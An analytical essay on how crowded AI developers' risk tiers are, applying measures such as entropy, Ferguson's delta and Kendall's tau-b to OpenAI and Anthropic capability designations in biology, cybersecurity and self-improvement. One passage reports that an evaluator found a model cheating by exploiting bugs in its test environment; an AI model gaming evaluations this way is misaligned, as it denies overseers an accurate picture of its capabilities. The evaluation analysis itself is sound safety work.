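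The mismatch is worse in cybersecurity. GPT-6 Astra is rated Critical, while Claude Mythos 5.1 has no cyber tier. Listing Mythos 5.1 as "below Critical" in a table of both companies' models would invent a designation that Anthropic never made. The share of a developer's models in its fullest tier is safer to compare than the tiers themselves, because it describes how the developer's own ladder divides its own models. In the second half of 2026, that share was 100% in biology at both OpenAI and Anthropic, so neither company's biology tiers separated its new models. This does not imply that the two companies' models were equally dangerous.

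## Measuring how crowded the tiers are

The share of models in the fullest tier is a rough measure because it ignores where the other models sit. Suppose 12 of a developer's 20 models are in High. The share is 60% whether the other eight are all in the tier below or split equally between the tiers above and below, but the labels separate more pairs of models when the eight are split. Several other measures use the counts in every tier, and they too require only each model's designation.

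### Two invented ladders

Two hypothetical developers each have 20 models and a ladder of three tiers: below High, High and Critical. The first has an even ladder, with 8 models below High, 8 in High and 4 in Critical. The second has a crowded ladder, with 2 models below High, 17 in High and 1 in Critical. The fullest tier holds 40% of the models on the even ladder and 85% on the crowded one.

The tie share is the share of all pairs of models that are in the same tier. Twenty models make 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs. On the even ladder, the two tiers of eight contain 28 pairs each and the tier of four contains 6, so 62 pairs are tied, or 33%. On the crowded ladder, the 17 models in High make 136 pairs and the two models below High make one more, so 137 pairs are tied, or 72%.

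Economists use the Herfindahl index to measure how far a few firms dominate a market. It is the sum of the squared shares. The even ladder has an index of 0.40² + 0.40² + 0.20² = 0.36, and the crowded ladder has 0.10² + 0.85² + 0.05² = 0.735. The index is slightly higher than the tie share because it also pairs each model with itself. The tie share is the better choice for a short list of models, where this difference matters. For example, three models in three different tiers have a tie share of zero but an index of 0.33.

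Shannon entropy measures how much a reader learns on average from finding out a model's tier. It is the sum of each tier's share times the base-2 logarithm of that share, with the sign reversed. The unit is the bit, which is the information in the result of a fair coin toss. The even ladder's tiers contribute 0.529, 0.529 and 0.464 bits, for a total of 1.52. The crowded ladder's tiers contribute 0.332, 0.199 and 0.216 bits, for a total of 0.75. The maximum for three tiers is 1.58 bits, reached when all three are equally full.

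Entropy in bits is easier to interpret when converted into the effective number of tiers, which is the number of equally full tiers that would carry the same information. It equals two to the power of the entropy. The even ladder has 2.87 effective tiers. The crowded one has 1.68, so its three tiers carry less information than two equally full tiers would.

Entropy is more sensitive than the tie share to tiers with very few models. If the crowded ladder's only Critical model moved below High, the entropy would fall from 0.75 to 0.61 bits, while the tie share would rise only from 72% to 73%.

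### Ferguson's delta

Ferguson's delta, proposed in 1949, measures how well a psychological test separates the people who take it. *Questionnaire discrimination* (Hankins, 2007) describes it as the number of differences observed between people divided by the largest number possible. Delta is 0 when everyone has the same score and 1 when every possible score occurs equally often. For a ladder, it is (1 − H) / (1 − 1/k), where H is the Herfindahl index and k is the number of tiers. The even ladder has a delta of 0.64 / 0.667 = 0.96, and the crowded ladder has 0.265 / 0.667 = 0.40.

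Hankins extended the formula to questions with more than two possible answers and tried it on a British household survey in which 14,761 people had answered twelve four-option questions about their mental health. Scoring the responses from 0 to 3 gave a delta of 0.96. Merging them into two groups, scored 0 and 1, reduced delta to 0.73 and left 54% of people with the lowest score. The two methods were about equally reliable, and their scores correlated at 0.90, so the usual checks would not have revealed the loss. OpenAI's 2025 merger of its low and medium tiers is a comparable case.

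Hankins notes that delta also works for a single question, which is the closest equivalent to a ladder. But a high delta doesn't mean that a ladder has many useful tiers. Terluin, Knol and colleagues (2009) point out in *Understanding Ferguson's δ* that delta is 1 whenever all categories are equally full, even if there are only two. A ladder with two equally full tiers therefore has the same delta as one with ten, although the effective number of tiers is 2 in the first and 10 in the second.

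The table below gives all the measures for the two invented ladders. In the formulas, p is a tier's share of the models, f is the number of models in it, n is the total number of models and k is the number of tiers.

| Measure | Formula | Even ladder (8, 8, 4) | Crowded ladder (2, 17, 1) | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share in the fullest tier | largest p | 40% | 85% | How the other models divide |
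| Tie share | Σ f(f − 1) / n(n − 1) | 33% | 72% | Most of the difference between a thinly filled tier and an empty one |
| Herfindahl index | Σ p² | 0.36 | 0.735 | The same, and it overstates crowding in short lists |
| Shannon entropy | −Σ p log₂ p | 1.52 bits | 0.75 bits | Which tier is crowded |
| Effective number of tiers | 2 to the power of the entropy | 2.87 | 1.68 | Which tier is crowded |
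| Ferguson's delta | (1 − Σ p²) / (1 − 1/k) | 0.96 | 0.40 | How many tiers the ladder has |

None of these measures accounts for the order of the tiers. A ladder with 17 models in its lowest tier has the same values as one with 17 in its highest, so an auditor has to look at the counts to tell a floor effect from a ceiling effect.

For ladders with the same number of tiers and models, the tie share, the Herfindahl index and delta always rank them in the same order of crowding, because all three depend on the sum of the squared counts. Their agreement is therefore not extra evidence of crowding. The tie share and the effective number of tiers are enough for most audits if the auditor also publishes the counts.

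### The 15% rule in health questionnaires

Health researchers have a rule of thumb for ceiling effects. McHorney and Tarlov applied it to five health questionnaires in *Individual-patient monitoring in clinical practice* (1995), where a questionnaire failed if more than 15% of patients had the best possible score or more than 15% had the worst. Terwee and colleagues covered floor and ceiling effects in *Quality criteria were proposed for measurement properties of health status questionnaires* (2007), drawing their criteria from existing guidelines and consensus within their research group. Later reviews, such as *Patient-reported outcome measures for hip preservation surgery*, credit them with the 15% figure. The threshold is a convention that suits scales with many possible scores.

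An even split on a three-tier ladder puts a third of the models in each tier. To keep both the top and bottom tiers at or below 15%, a developer would have to put at least 70% of its models in the middle. The rule therefore gives the wrong answer for both invented ladders. The crowded one passes, with 10% of its models at the bottom and 5% at the top, while the even one fails, with 40% at the bottom and 20% at the top.

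Health questionnaires with few levels have the same problem. McHorney and Tarlov studied the Dartmouth COOP charts, which rate nine aspects of health on five levels each. Among chronically ill patients, an average of 37% chose the best level. *Cross-cultural adaptation of the Young Disability Questionnaire-Spine into Turkish for children* applied a 15% cut-off to a five-level question about sleep and reported a floor effect because 23.1% of the children had the lowest score. An even split would have put 20% there, which is also above the cut-off. On the same questionnaire's two 0-to-100 scales, at most 1.5% of the children were at either end.

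Other researchers use a looser cut-off for single questions. *The Swedish RAND-36* uses 50% for single questions and 15% for whole scales, and *Reliability and validity of the Arabic version of the Early Onset Scoliosis* questionnaire accepts anything below 30%. An auditor could apply one of these figures to a ladder, but none of them comes from a study of three-tier scales. It is better to compare a ladder with an even split and with its own results from earlier years.

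### OpenAI's and Anthropic's ladders

The next table applies the measures to the designations collected earlier, which date from 2025 to autumn 2026. For each domain, it counts each distinct model once, includes the inferred tiers and leaves out models with no known tier. For Anthropic, ASL-3 and CB-1 count as one tier, with an empty tier above them. The counts are listed from the lowest tier to the highest.

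| Ladder | Models in each tier | Fullest tier | Entropy (bits) | Effective tiers | Tie share | Herfindahl index | Delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry | 5, 16, 0 | 76% | 0.79 | 1.73 | 62% | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity | 10, 8, 4 | 45% | 1.49 | 2.82 | 34% | 0.37 | 0.94 |
| OpenAI, AI self-improvement | 22, 1, 0 | 96% | 0.26 | 1.20 | 91% | 0.92 | 0.12 |
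| Anthropic, chemistry and biology | 3, 16, 0 | 84% | 0.63 | 1.55 | 72% | 0.73 | 0.40 |

OpenAI's cybersecurity ladder is close to the invented even ladder, and Anthropic's ladder has the same tie share and delta as the invented crowded one. OpenAI's self-improvement ladder is more crowded than either, but the crowding is at the bottom, so its near-total tie share is a floor effect.

The 15% rule also fails on the biology ladder. No OpenAI model is Critical in biology, so the ladder has no ceiling effect under the rule, even though 16 of the 21 models are in High, the highest tier in use. It does have a floor effect under the rule, because 24% of the models are below High. The empty tier is also a problem for delta, which is 0.54 if the auditor counts Critical and 0.73 if not. Entropy and the tie share are the same either way.

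These totals cover more than a year of releases, and the cybersecurity tiers mostly separate older models from newer ones. Of the 231 pairs of models with known cyber tiers, 34% are tied. But of the 60 pairs that OpenAI released in the same half-year, 40 (67%) are tied.

Anthropic's ladder has 1.98 effective tiers and a tie share of 43% for the seven models from 2025. The twelve distinct models from 2026 are all in one tier, so the effective number of tiers is 1, the tie share is 100%, and entropy and delta are both zero.

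### Small counts and related models

A complete list of releases describes the past without sampling error, but an auditor who uses it to predict how the tiers will sort future models faces uncertainty. In the second half of 2026, all seven OpenAI models with a known biology tier are High. If each new model had a one-in-ten chance of landing in another tier, OpenAI would have a 48% chance of releasing seven in a row at High. At 95% confidence, seven out of seven is compatible with a chance as high as 35% that the next model lands in another tier.

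A single release can also change the measures a lot. If OpenAI released an eighth model and placed it below High, the tie share for that half-year would fall from 100% to 75%, the effective number of tiers would rise from 1 to 1.46, and delta would rise from 0 to 0.33. In self-improvement, all of the ladder's measured resolution comes from GPT-6.2 Astra, because the other 22 models are tied.

Hankins's software estimates the uncertainty in delta by bootstrapping, which means drawing many new samples from the data, with repeats allowed, and recalculating delta each time. With 14,761 survey respondents, the 95% limits for the two-group scoring were 0.723 and 0.739. For the 21 biology designations, they would be roughly 0.2 and 0.7, too wide to support fine comparisons. Bootstrapping can't measure the uncertainty when all the models are in one tier, because every new sample is then identical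 and both limits are zero, however uncertain delta really is.

These calculations also assume that each designation is a separate finding, which is often untrue of models from the same family. If the three GPT-5.6 models are counted as one and the two GPT-6.2 models as one, the seven High designations in biology become four, and the chance that the next model lands in another tier could be as high as 53%. Giving the August versions of Sol and Luna their own rows would instead make the biology ladder look more crowded, raising its tie share from 62% to 64%.

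Missing models are less of a problem for the totals. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists system cards for GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra, which are not in the counts. Whatever tiers these three are in, the cybersecurity tie share would stay between 31% and 37%, but the biology figure could be anywhere from 48% to 66%. An auditor who can't find every card can publish ranges like these instead of single numbers.

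### When a crowded tier is correct

The main objection to all these measures is that a crowded tier may be the right result. Terluin and colleagues make this argument against delta, using a depression questionnaire. Delta was 0.295 among 3,852 employees, 85% of whom had the lowest score, and 0.977 among 177 patients with depressive symptoms. The questionnaire was reliable in both groups. Most of the employees weren't depressed, and Terluin and colleagues see no reason for a depression scale to separate people who have no symptoms. They conclude that delta describes a population, not a questionnaire, and recommend abandoning it.

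The first half of that conclusion applies to ladders too. If all twelve of Anthropic's models from 2026 can give a novice substantial help with known weapons, they all belong in CB-1. The fall from 1.98 effective tiers to 1 would then reflect better models rather than a worse ladder. An auditor can still use the measures, because an auditor wants to know whether a ladder separates a particular set of models, whereas Terluin and colleagues wanted a fixed property of a questionnaire.

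How alike the models are depends on the ability being compared. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5.5 scored close to Opus 5.5 on three automated tests related to CB-1, which suggests that putting them in the same tier loses little information about known weapons. For novel weapons, Anthropic estimates that Haiku 5.5's abilities are well below those of Opus 5.5. Both models are below CB-2, so their shared tier doesn't show this difference. That may not affect which safeguards CB-1 requires, but it would matter to someone judging how close each model is to CB-2.

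A ladder can spread models well and still place them in the wrong tiers. If a developer assigned its models to three tiers at random, with equal odds, the tie share would be about 33%, the same as for the invented even ladder, but the tiers would carry no information about capability. Terluin and colleagues show the same weakness in delta with a simulation. They spread 30 people evenly over ten scores and then added random error. Some people who differed ended up with the same score, some who were equal ended up with different scores, and at least one pair changed places. Delta fell only from 1 to 0.98.

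*Discrimination and reliability* (Hankins, 2008) replied to earlier critics by restating that delta measures only whether people score differently. According to Terluin and colleagues, Hankins also held that delta makes sense only for a measurement already known to be valid and reliable. Developers' designations don't clearly meet that condition. For example, when OpenAI placed ChatGPT agent in High, it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Every measure here treats that designation the same as one based on strong evidence.

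A high tie share therefore shows that the tiers give little information about how a developer's models differ. It doesn't show that any model is in the wrong tier or that the developer should have set different thresholds. To find out whether tied models differ in capability, an auditor needs evidence other than their tiers.

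## Checking tiers against finer measures of capability

To check whether models in the same tier differ in capability, an auditor can compare them on a finer measure that doesn't depend on the tiers. Readers who knew only that a model was rated High would miss little if every High model scored between 70% and 72% on a good test of hacking, but they would miss a lot if the scores ranged from 40% to 95%.

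### Choosing a yardstick

Tests in a tier's own domain come closest to the danger the tier describes. For biology, OpenAI asks its models about laboratory work that has gone wrong. For cybersecurity, it sets them capture-the-flag challenges and has them attack real software in a sealed environment. But OpenAI also uses these tests to help assign models to tiers. If a model is rated High partly because it did well on a test, its lead over lower-tier models on that test isn't independent evidence that the boundary is in the right place. This matters less when comparing models within High, but an auditor checking the boundary needs tests from outside the company.

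The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack from beginning to end. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a corporate network and takes 32 steps to complete. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed it in 7 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10, although both are rated High. With only ten attempts each, a gap at least this wide would occur by chance about 7% of the time if the two models were equally capable. AISI cautions that its ranges are smaller and simpler than real company networks. It concluded that Sol can attack at least small, weakly defended networks once it has access and instructions to attack.

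METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures their time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do the software tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. This measure is more relevant to self-improvement than to biology or hacking. It is of little use for Sol, because METR detected an unusually high rate of cheating, including exploiting bugs in the test environment, and did not consider the result a robust measure of the model's capabilities.

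Epoch AI, a research institute, combines scores from many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single scale of general capability. The index covers models from many developers and several years, so an auditor can use it to compare two models that never took the same domain test.

General ability is not the same as hazard, though. GPT-5.5 Pro scored five points higher on the index than GPT-5.4 but solved none of the problems in an OpenAI test of predicting which proteins bind to a target, while GPT-5.4 solved 3.5%. Even the domain tests are only a rough guide to hazard, because a model that answers questions about failed experiments may still not help a novice succeed in a laboratory. OpenAI acknowledges that further wet-lab studies, which test how much a model helps people with real laboratory work, could overturn its decision to treat the GPT-5.6 models as High.

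### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

At the end of November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared capability thresholds that developers could pass only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards. It named perplexity, used alongside other evaluations, as the most promising basis for those thresholds. To pass the first threshold, a developer would mainly have to show that people can still monitor its models.

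Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Lower values are better. A perplexity of 2 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Developers usually report the logarithm of perplexity. The effective number of tiers applies much the same calculation to a tier system.

About a week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed log-perplexity as a measure for comparing developers and published OpenAI's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, log-perplexity on OpenAI's main evaluation set was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Major new abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity appeared below 0.8. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, GPT-4's figure corresponds to a perplexity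 of about 2.5.

Two models will almost never tie on perplexity because it is continuous, but scores from different laboratories are hard to compare. Mint's *Explained* quotes Pachocki's caveat that developers use different evaluation datasets and train on different mixtures of data. He hopes greater openness will make comparisons across companies possible. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief also thinks the laboratories' scores aren't directly comparable. Infocom, a Greek technology outlet, adds that OpenAI's figures come from its internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

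Pachocki also cautions that perplexity doesn't register the gains models make by reasoning step by step before they answer, and this caveat matters more for an auditor of the existing tiers. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Over the same period, OpenAI's scores on Epoch's index rose by 28 points, and its models crossed into High in biology. An auditor relying on perplexity alone would have seen almost no difference between the models on either side of that boundary. Perplexity may be more useful for later models, since the same graph shows it improving again from GPT-5.3 onwards.

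### Five High models on one cyber test

OpenAI's capture-the-flag test for GPT-5.6 has 63 challenges. Sol solved 96.7%, followed by Terra, GPT-5.5, Luna and GPT-5.4 in that order. All five models are rated High in cybersecurity, so the tier doesn't separate any of the ten pairs of models that the test puts in order.

The test has only 63 challenges, so neighbouring models could change places if OpenAI ran it again. ExploitGym is a larger test, with 869 challenges, in which a model must build a working attack from a known software flaw. OpenAI describes three groups in the results: GPT-5.4 with Luna, GPT-5.5 with Terra, and Sol in front. This grouping supports eight of the ten comparisons between models. The other two, between models in the same group, are close.

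Irregular, a security company, found a smaller lead for Sol, judging its offensive abilities about equal to GPT-5.5's or slightly stronger. On Irregular's hardest suite, in which models must find and exploit unknown flaws in current products, Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges (10%) and GPT-5.5 solved 11 of 205 (5%). An auditor can be fairly confident that the High tier in cybersecurity includes models of different strengths, but not about how much the best two differ.

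OpenAI already relies on this finer order. It tested whether Sol could find and exploit severe flaws in hardened, widely used software, and concluded that Sol was below Critical. It concluded the same about Terra and Luna because they were weaker than Sol on tests such as capture-the-flag.

For this test, OpenAI picked challenges that GPT-5.3-Codex, another High model, rarely solved. That selection makes GPT-5.3-Codex look weaker than it is, so an auditor should leave it out of the ranking. OpenAI plots scores against reasoning effort, and the auditor should compare models at matching settings, because a small model at high effort might beat a larger one at low effort. OpenAI also reruns older models for each new system card, using recent versions, so scores from different cards may not be comparable.

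### Gaps across a boundary and inside a tier

Two models in the same tier are often no closer on Epoch AI's index than two models on either side of a tier boundary, which suggests that tiers do not track general ability closely. The scores below come from one edition of Epoch's table, whose latest models date from June 2026.

o3 was rated below High in biology and scored 147.1 on the index, while GPT-5 was rated High and scored 150.0, a gap of 2.9 points across the boundary. The gap between o3-pro and GPT-5 was probably smaller, since Epoch AI lists o3-pro after o3 among the models at the frontier of the index.

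The gaps within High are larger. GPT-5.5 scored 158.6, 8.6 points above GPT-5. GPT-5.5 Pro, which wasn't in the earlier list of designations, scored 161.3. If OpenAI treats it like GPT-5.5 Thinking, as seems likely, the High tier in biology contains models 11.3 points apart, almost four times the gap between o3 and GPT-5.

Epoch's confidence intervals for o3 (144.4 to 153.0) and GPT-5 (147.3 to 156.3) overlap for most of their length, so the two may be equally capable in general. The interval for GPT-5.5 begins at 156.4, just above the top of GPT-5's. Epoch's index therefore gives better evidence of a difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which are both in the High tier, than between o3 and GPT-5, which are in different tiers.

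The contrast is even greater on Anthropic's ladder for chemical and biological risk. Claude Haiku 4.5 (ASL-2) and Claude Opus 4 (ASL-3) are in different tiers but scored 142.9 and 143.1 on the index. Claude Fable 5 scored 17.9 points higher than Opus 4, yet its tier, CB-1, is in effect the same as ASL-3. The best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, so that gap represents roughly 15 months of progress.

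An auditor should also take all scores from a single edition of the table, because Epoch recalculates the index as new results arrive. The score for the March 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro differs by 0.3 points between two editions. Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4 are only 0.2 points apart, so taking their scores from different editions could reverse their order.

This doesn't show that OpenAI or Anthropic put a model in the wrong tier, because a small gain in general ability can accompany a large gain in one dangerous skill. Anthropic's ASL-3 designation of Opus 4 was also precautionary. In addition, tiers can separate models that the index does not. Epoch gives GPT-5.1 one score whether it reasons at length or not at all, but OpenAI put GPT-5.1 Instant below High in biology and appears to have put GPT-5.1 Thinking in High.

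### Measuring agreement with a yardstick

With more than a few models, an auditor needs a summary of how well the tiers agree with the finer measure. Rank measures summarize this agreement by comparing models in pairs. A pair is concordant if the model in the higher tier also has the higher score, and discordant if it has the lower score. Two models in the same tier are tied, whatever their scores.

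Goodman and Kruskal's gamma is (C − D) / (C + D), where C is the number of concordant pairs and D is the number of discordant pairs. It ranges from −1, when the tiers reverse the finer measure's order, to 1, when every pair that the tiers separate is in the same order on both. Tied pairs don't enter the formula.

This makes gamma misleading for a crowded ladder. Suppose the yardstick gives all 20 models in the invented crowded ladder (2, 17 and 1 per tier) different scores and never contradicts the tiers. The tiers correctly separate 53 of the 190 pairs (28%) and get none wrong, so gamma is 1.0. Someone who saw only that figure might think the ladder was excellent, although it leaves most pairs tied.

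Kendall's tau-b penalizes a ladder for ties. Its formula is (C − D) / √((N − T)(N − U)), where N is the number of pairs, T the number tied on tier and U the number tied on the yardstick. The crowded ladder's tau-b is 53 / √(53 × 190), or 0.53. When the order is perfect and the yardstick has no ties, tau-b equals the square root of the share of pairs that the tiers separate. The invented even ladder, with 8, 8 and 4 models, separates 128 pairs and has a tau-b of 0.82.

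A low tau-b can therefore come from crowding, errors in the order, or both. Gamma helps to distinguish them. Suppose the crowded ladder's one Critical model really scores above eight of the High models and below the other nine. The ladder then has 44 concordant pairs and 9 discordant pairs, so gamma falls from 1.0 to 0.66 and tau-b from 0.53 to 0.35. One misplaced model has this much effect on gamma because gamma depends on only these 53 pairs.

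Rank measures ignore how far apart the models are. To take distance into account, an auditor can calculate how much of the variance in yardstick scores lies between tiers:

1. Find the average score of all the models and the average in each tier.
2. Square the distance of each tier's average from the overall average, multiply by the number of models in the tier, and add up the results.
3. Square each model's distance from the overall average and add up the results.
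4. Divide the first total by the second.

The share of score variation that lies between tiers would be 100% if every model had its tier's average score, and zero if all the tiers had the same average. With 20 models at evenly spaced scores from 1 to 20, again in perfect order, the share is 87% for the even ladder and 39% for the crowded one. Most of the variation on the crowded ladder is among models in High, which all have the same label.

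An outlier can distort this measure. If the crowded ladder's Critical model scored 60 instead of 20, the share between tiers would rise from 39% to 86%, although the other 19 models would be just as hard to tell apart. An auditor should therefore also publish the share of pairs separated.

The next table applies the measures to seven OpenAI models (o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5) and twelve Anthropic models, with Epoch's index as the yardstick. It uses the reasoning version of each OpenAI model and includes the inferred biology tiers. ASL-3 and CB-1 again count as one tier. The gap at the boundary is the difference between the highest score below it and the lowest score above it.

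| Ladder | Models below and above the boundary | Gap at the boundary | Range inside the upper tier | Pairs separated | Gamma | Tau-b | Variance between tiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry | 1 and 6 | 2.7 points | 8.8 points | 6 of 21 (29%) | 1.0 | 0.53 | 40% |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity | 4 and 3 | 2.1 points | 2.8 points | 12 of 21 (57%) | 1.0 | 0.76 | 74% |
| Anthropic, chemistry and biology | 3 and 9 | 0.2 points | 17.9 points | 27 of 66 (41%) | 1.0 | 0.64 | 39% |

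Gamma is 1.0 on all three ladders, so by that measure they are equally good. By the other measures, OpenAI's cyber tiers capture much more of the variation in general ability among the same seven models than its biology tiers do. The biology ladder separates only o3 from the rest.

Some of the perfect order arises because newer models tend to have both higher index scores and higher tiers. Scores and tiers would therefore agree to some extent even if the tiers had little to do with the danger in question. The order on Anthropic's ladder is also fragile, because the intervals for Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4 almost coincide. If those two models changed places, gamma would fall to 0.93.

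### When the test itself is full

Models can differ a lot and still share a tier, so an auditor who finds most models in one tier may compare their scores on a test. If the test is saturated, those scores will also be nearly the same, and the auditor may wrongly conclude that the models are alike. A test is saturated when models already answer nearly all the questions they can be expected to answer, which leaves a better model little room to score higher.

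Sol solved all but about two of the 63 challenges in the capture-the-flag test, and OpenAI calls the test saturated. A successor could gain at most 3.3 percentage points. The test can still show that Terra is weaker than Sol, but it may understate the difference. OpenAI had already replaced an earlier set of challenges because models were solving most of them. It chose the new ones to be hard for a model released in February 2026, but by July Sol could solve nearly all of them.

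Whether a test has reached its ceiling can depend on how it is scored. In another of Irregular's suites, Sol and GPT-5.5 each solved all 22 medium and hard challenges at least once, so they tie at the maximum if one success is enough. But their average success rates on the part of the suite about evading detection were 56% and 54%, so a better model could still score much higher by that measure.

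AISI's results show how a harder test can help when a model scores near the top of an easier one. On AISI's expert-level challenges, Sol scored 95% and GPT-5.5 scored 85%, with margins of error of about 10 and 12 points, so Sol had little room to score higher. Neither model completed a harder cyber range called Doing Life, but Sol reached step 21 of 23 in three of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 did so in one.

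OpenAI says that two of its four biology tests for High may be saturated. One of them has 60 multiple-choice questions about hands-on knowledge that researchers rarely write down. Terra scored highest of the GPT-5.6 models, at 84.1% with refusals counted as correct. GPT-5.4 had scored 83.8% on the same basis, and GPT-5.5 had scored higher than Terra. Each question is worth 1.7 points, so Terra and GPT-5.4 differ by less than one question.

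The highest meaningful score on a test can be well below 100% if some of its questions are ambiguous or have disputed answers. The experts' most common answers to this test score only 80%, so 84% may be close to that limit.

The case for saturation is weaker for the other test, TroubleshootingBench, in which models find errors in unpublished laboratory protocols. Sol scored 48.0%, below GPT-5.5, and OpenAI suggests saturation and noise as explanations. A test could be saturated at 48% only if about half its questions were practically unanswerable. I find noise more plausible. With 156 questions, the margin of error on a score near 48% is about 8 points either way, before counting variation between runs. Sol may also be no better than GPT-5.5 at this task.

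An outside test suggests that the two models differ in biology. When SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks, ran the World-Class Bio benchmark, Sol scored 68.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 59.7%. On a task that involved reproducing published biological AI models, a special version of GPT-5.6 led by only 3 points. An auditor who looked only at OpenAI's two doubtful tests would have ranked GPT-5.5 higher.

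Combining benchmarks reduces ceiling effects but doesn't eliminate them. Epoch fits an S-shaped curve to each benchmark's scores to show how they rise with general capability. The steeper the curve, the narrower the range over which the benchmark separates models, and the faster scores reach the ceiling. Because Epoch's index combines many benchmarks, it can still rank models after scores on some of them have reached the ceiling.

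When developers replace a test because models score near its maximum, they can keep results comparable by running older models on the new test. OpenAI did this when it revised its self-improvement tests for GPT-5.6, because models were nearing the maximum score on one test and another contained unsolvable problems. On 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research, Sol and Terra did meaningfully better than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4. All four models are below High in self-improvement, so the bottom tier hides differences between models just as a crowded High tier does.

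### The distance from High to Critical

Each of OpenAI's biology tests has a preset score, called its indicative level. Comparing the models' scores with the indicative levels for High and Critical gives an idea of how wide a range of capability the High tier covers. The table uses the best score OpenAI reports for any GPT-5.6 model.

| Test | Threshold | Indicative level | Best GPT-5.6 score | Score as a share of the level |
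|---|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | High | 31% | 55.5% (Sol) | 179% |
| Correcting published protocols | High | 54% | 43.5% (Sol) | 81% |
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | High | 80% | 84.1% (Terra) | 105% |
| TroubleshootingBench | High | 36.4% | 48.0% (Sol) | 132% |
| Predicting how well virus shells package | Critical | 0.600 | 0.529 (Sol) | 88% |
| Predicting which proteins bind | Critical | 30% | 7.6% (Sol) | 25% |
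| Designing DNA that binds to given proteins | Critical | 90% | 13.7% (Sol) | 15% |

For High, OpenAI set the level on three of the tests at roughly the score that only the best fifth of experts reached. On the tacit knowledge test, it used the experts' most common answers. The GPT-5.6 models passed three of these four levels. The levels for Critical are based on expert judgement about when a skill would start to matter, and Sol passed none of them.

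On two of the Critical tests, Sol is very far from the indicative level, so a model could improve a great deal and remain High. The gap seems much smaller on the virus-shell test, but that test is scored by the correlation between predicted and measured results, and a simple baseline already reaches 0.288. Measured from that baseline, Sol has covered 77% of the distance to the indicative level. Sol barely improved on GPT-5.5's score of 0.528.

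These results don't give a single width for the High tier, because the tests for High are mostly about fixing problems in laboratory work, while those for Critical are about designing biological molecules. A model could improve at one and not the other, so an auditor can report the distance on each test but shouldn't average the percentages in the last column.

The Critical tests are also poor at ranking the models now in High. The DNA test has a floor effect, with GPT-5.4 scoring 12.8%, GPT-5.5 13.8%, Sol 13.7% and GPT-5.5 Pro 16.5%. On its 550 tasks, the difference between GPT-5.5 and Sol is less than one task. Of OpenAI's seven biology tests, the virology and published-protocol tests look the most useful for comparing High models, because scores of 55.5% and 43.5% leave room for other models to score higher or lower.

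In cybersecurity, OpenAI's main test for Critical has no numerical threshold. Models spend several days searching widely used, hardened software for flaws and trying to turn them into working attacks. Sol used one memory flaw to take a controlled step towards an attack, whereas GPT-5.5 could only crash the program. Sol never produced a complete attack, which OpenAI treated as evidence that it had not reached Critical.

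How far a model is from Critical in capability is a poor guide to how soon the next model will get there. Less than two months after publishing these results, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical in cybersecurity. To track progress within High, an auditor needs a test that gives credit for incomplete attacks. ExploitBench gives such credit on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome. It checks 16 separate abilities, from reaching the faulty code to running code of the attacker's choice.

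## Base rates and what a High designation predicts

The probability that a model rated High in biology could actually help a novice make a weapon depends partly on how common that ability is among models in general, and partly on how many other models the developer has rated High.

### Defining the hazard

OpenAI's High tier in biology covers models that give novices with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating known threats. To count right and wrong designations, an auditor needs a testable version of this condition. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) defines one for a study of an Amazon model. Its biology novice has passed at least one college-level course in a relevant life science but hasn't finished a degree in the field. The novice plans an attack meant to cause at least 100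 casualties.

In their study, a model counts as giving material help if experts score plans written with it significantly higher than plans written with only a search engine, by at least a tenth of the scoring range. The gain must appear both when novices write a plan from scratch and when they revise an existing one.

These choices affect which models count as hazardous. OpenAI compares a model with the tools of 2021, while Gupta and colleagues compare it with what people can find online now. A model could therefore be hazardous by OpenAI's standard but not by theirs. The auditor also has to decide whether to judge the model with its safeguards on. OpenAI's High tier describes the ability itself, so the safeguards should be off.

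Below, a hazardous model is one that would give such a novice material help if it had no safeguards.

### From sensitivity to positive predictive value

A reader who sees a High designation wants to know its positive predictive value (PPV), the share of designated models that are hazardous. To calculate the PPV, the auditor needs the base rate, which is the share of all models that are hazardous, as well as the designation's sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of hazardous models that the developer designates, and specificity is the share of the other models that it leaves undesignated.

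Call the base rate b, the sensitivity s and the specificity c. Hazardous models that the developer designates make up s × b of all models. Harmless models that it designates by mistake make up (1 − c) × (1 − b). The PPV is the first quantity divided by the sum of the two:

PPV = sb / (sb + (1 − c)(1 − b))

Lift is the PPV divided by the base rate. It measures how many times more likely a model designated High is to be hazardous than a model picked at random. The table below assumes a developer with good tests, with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. The last two columns compare how often the developer would be right with how often it would be right if it ignored the tests and gave every model the more common answer.

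| Base rate | PPV | Lift | Right with the tests | Right from the base rate alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 8.3 | 90% | 99% |
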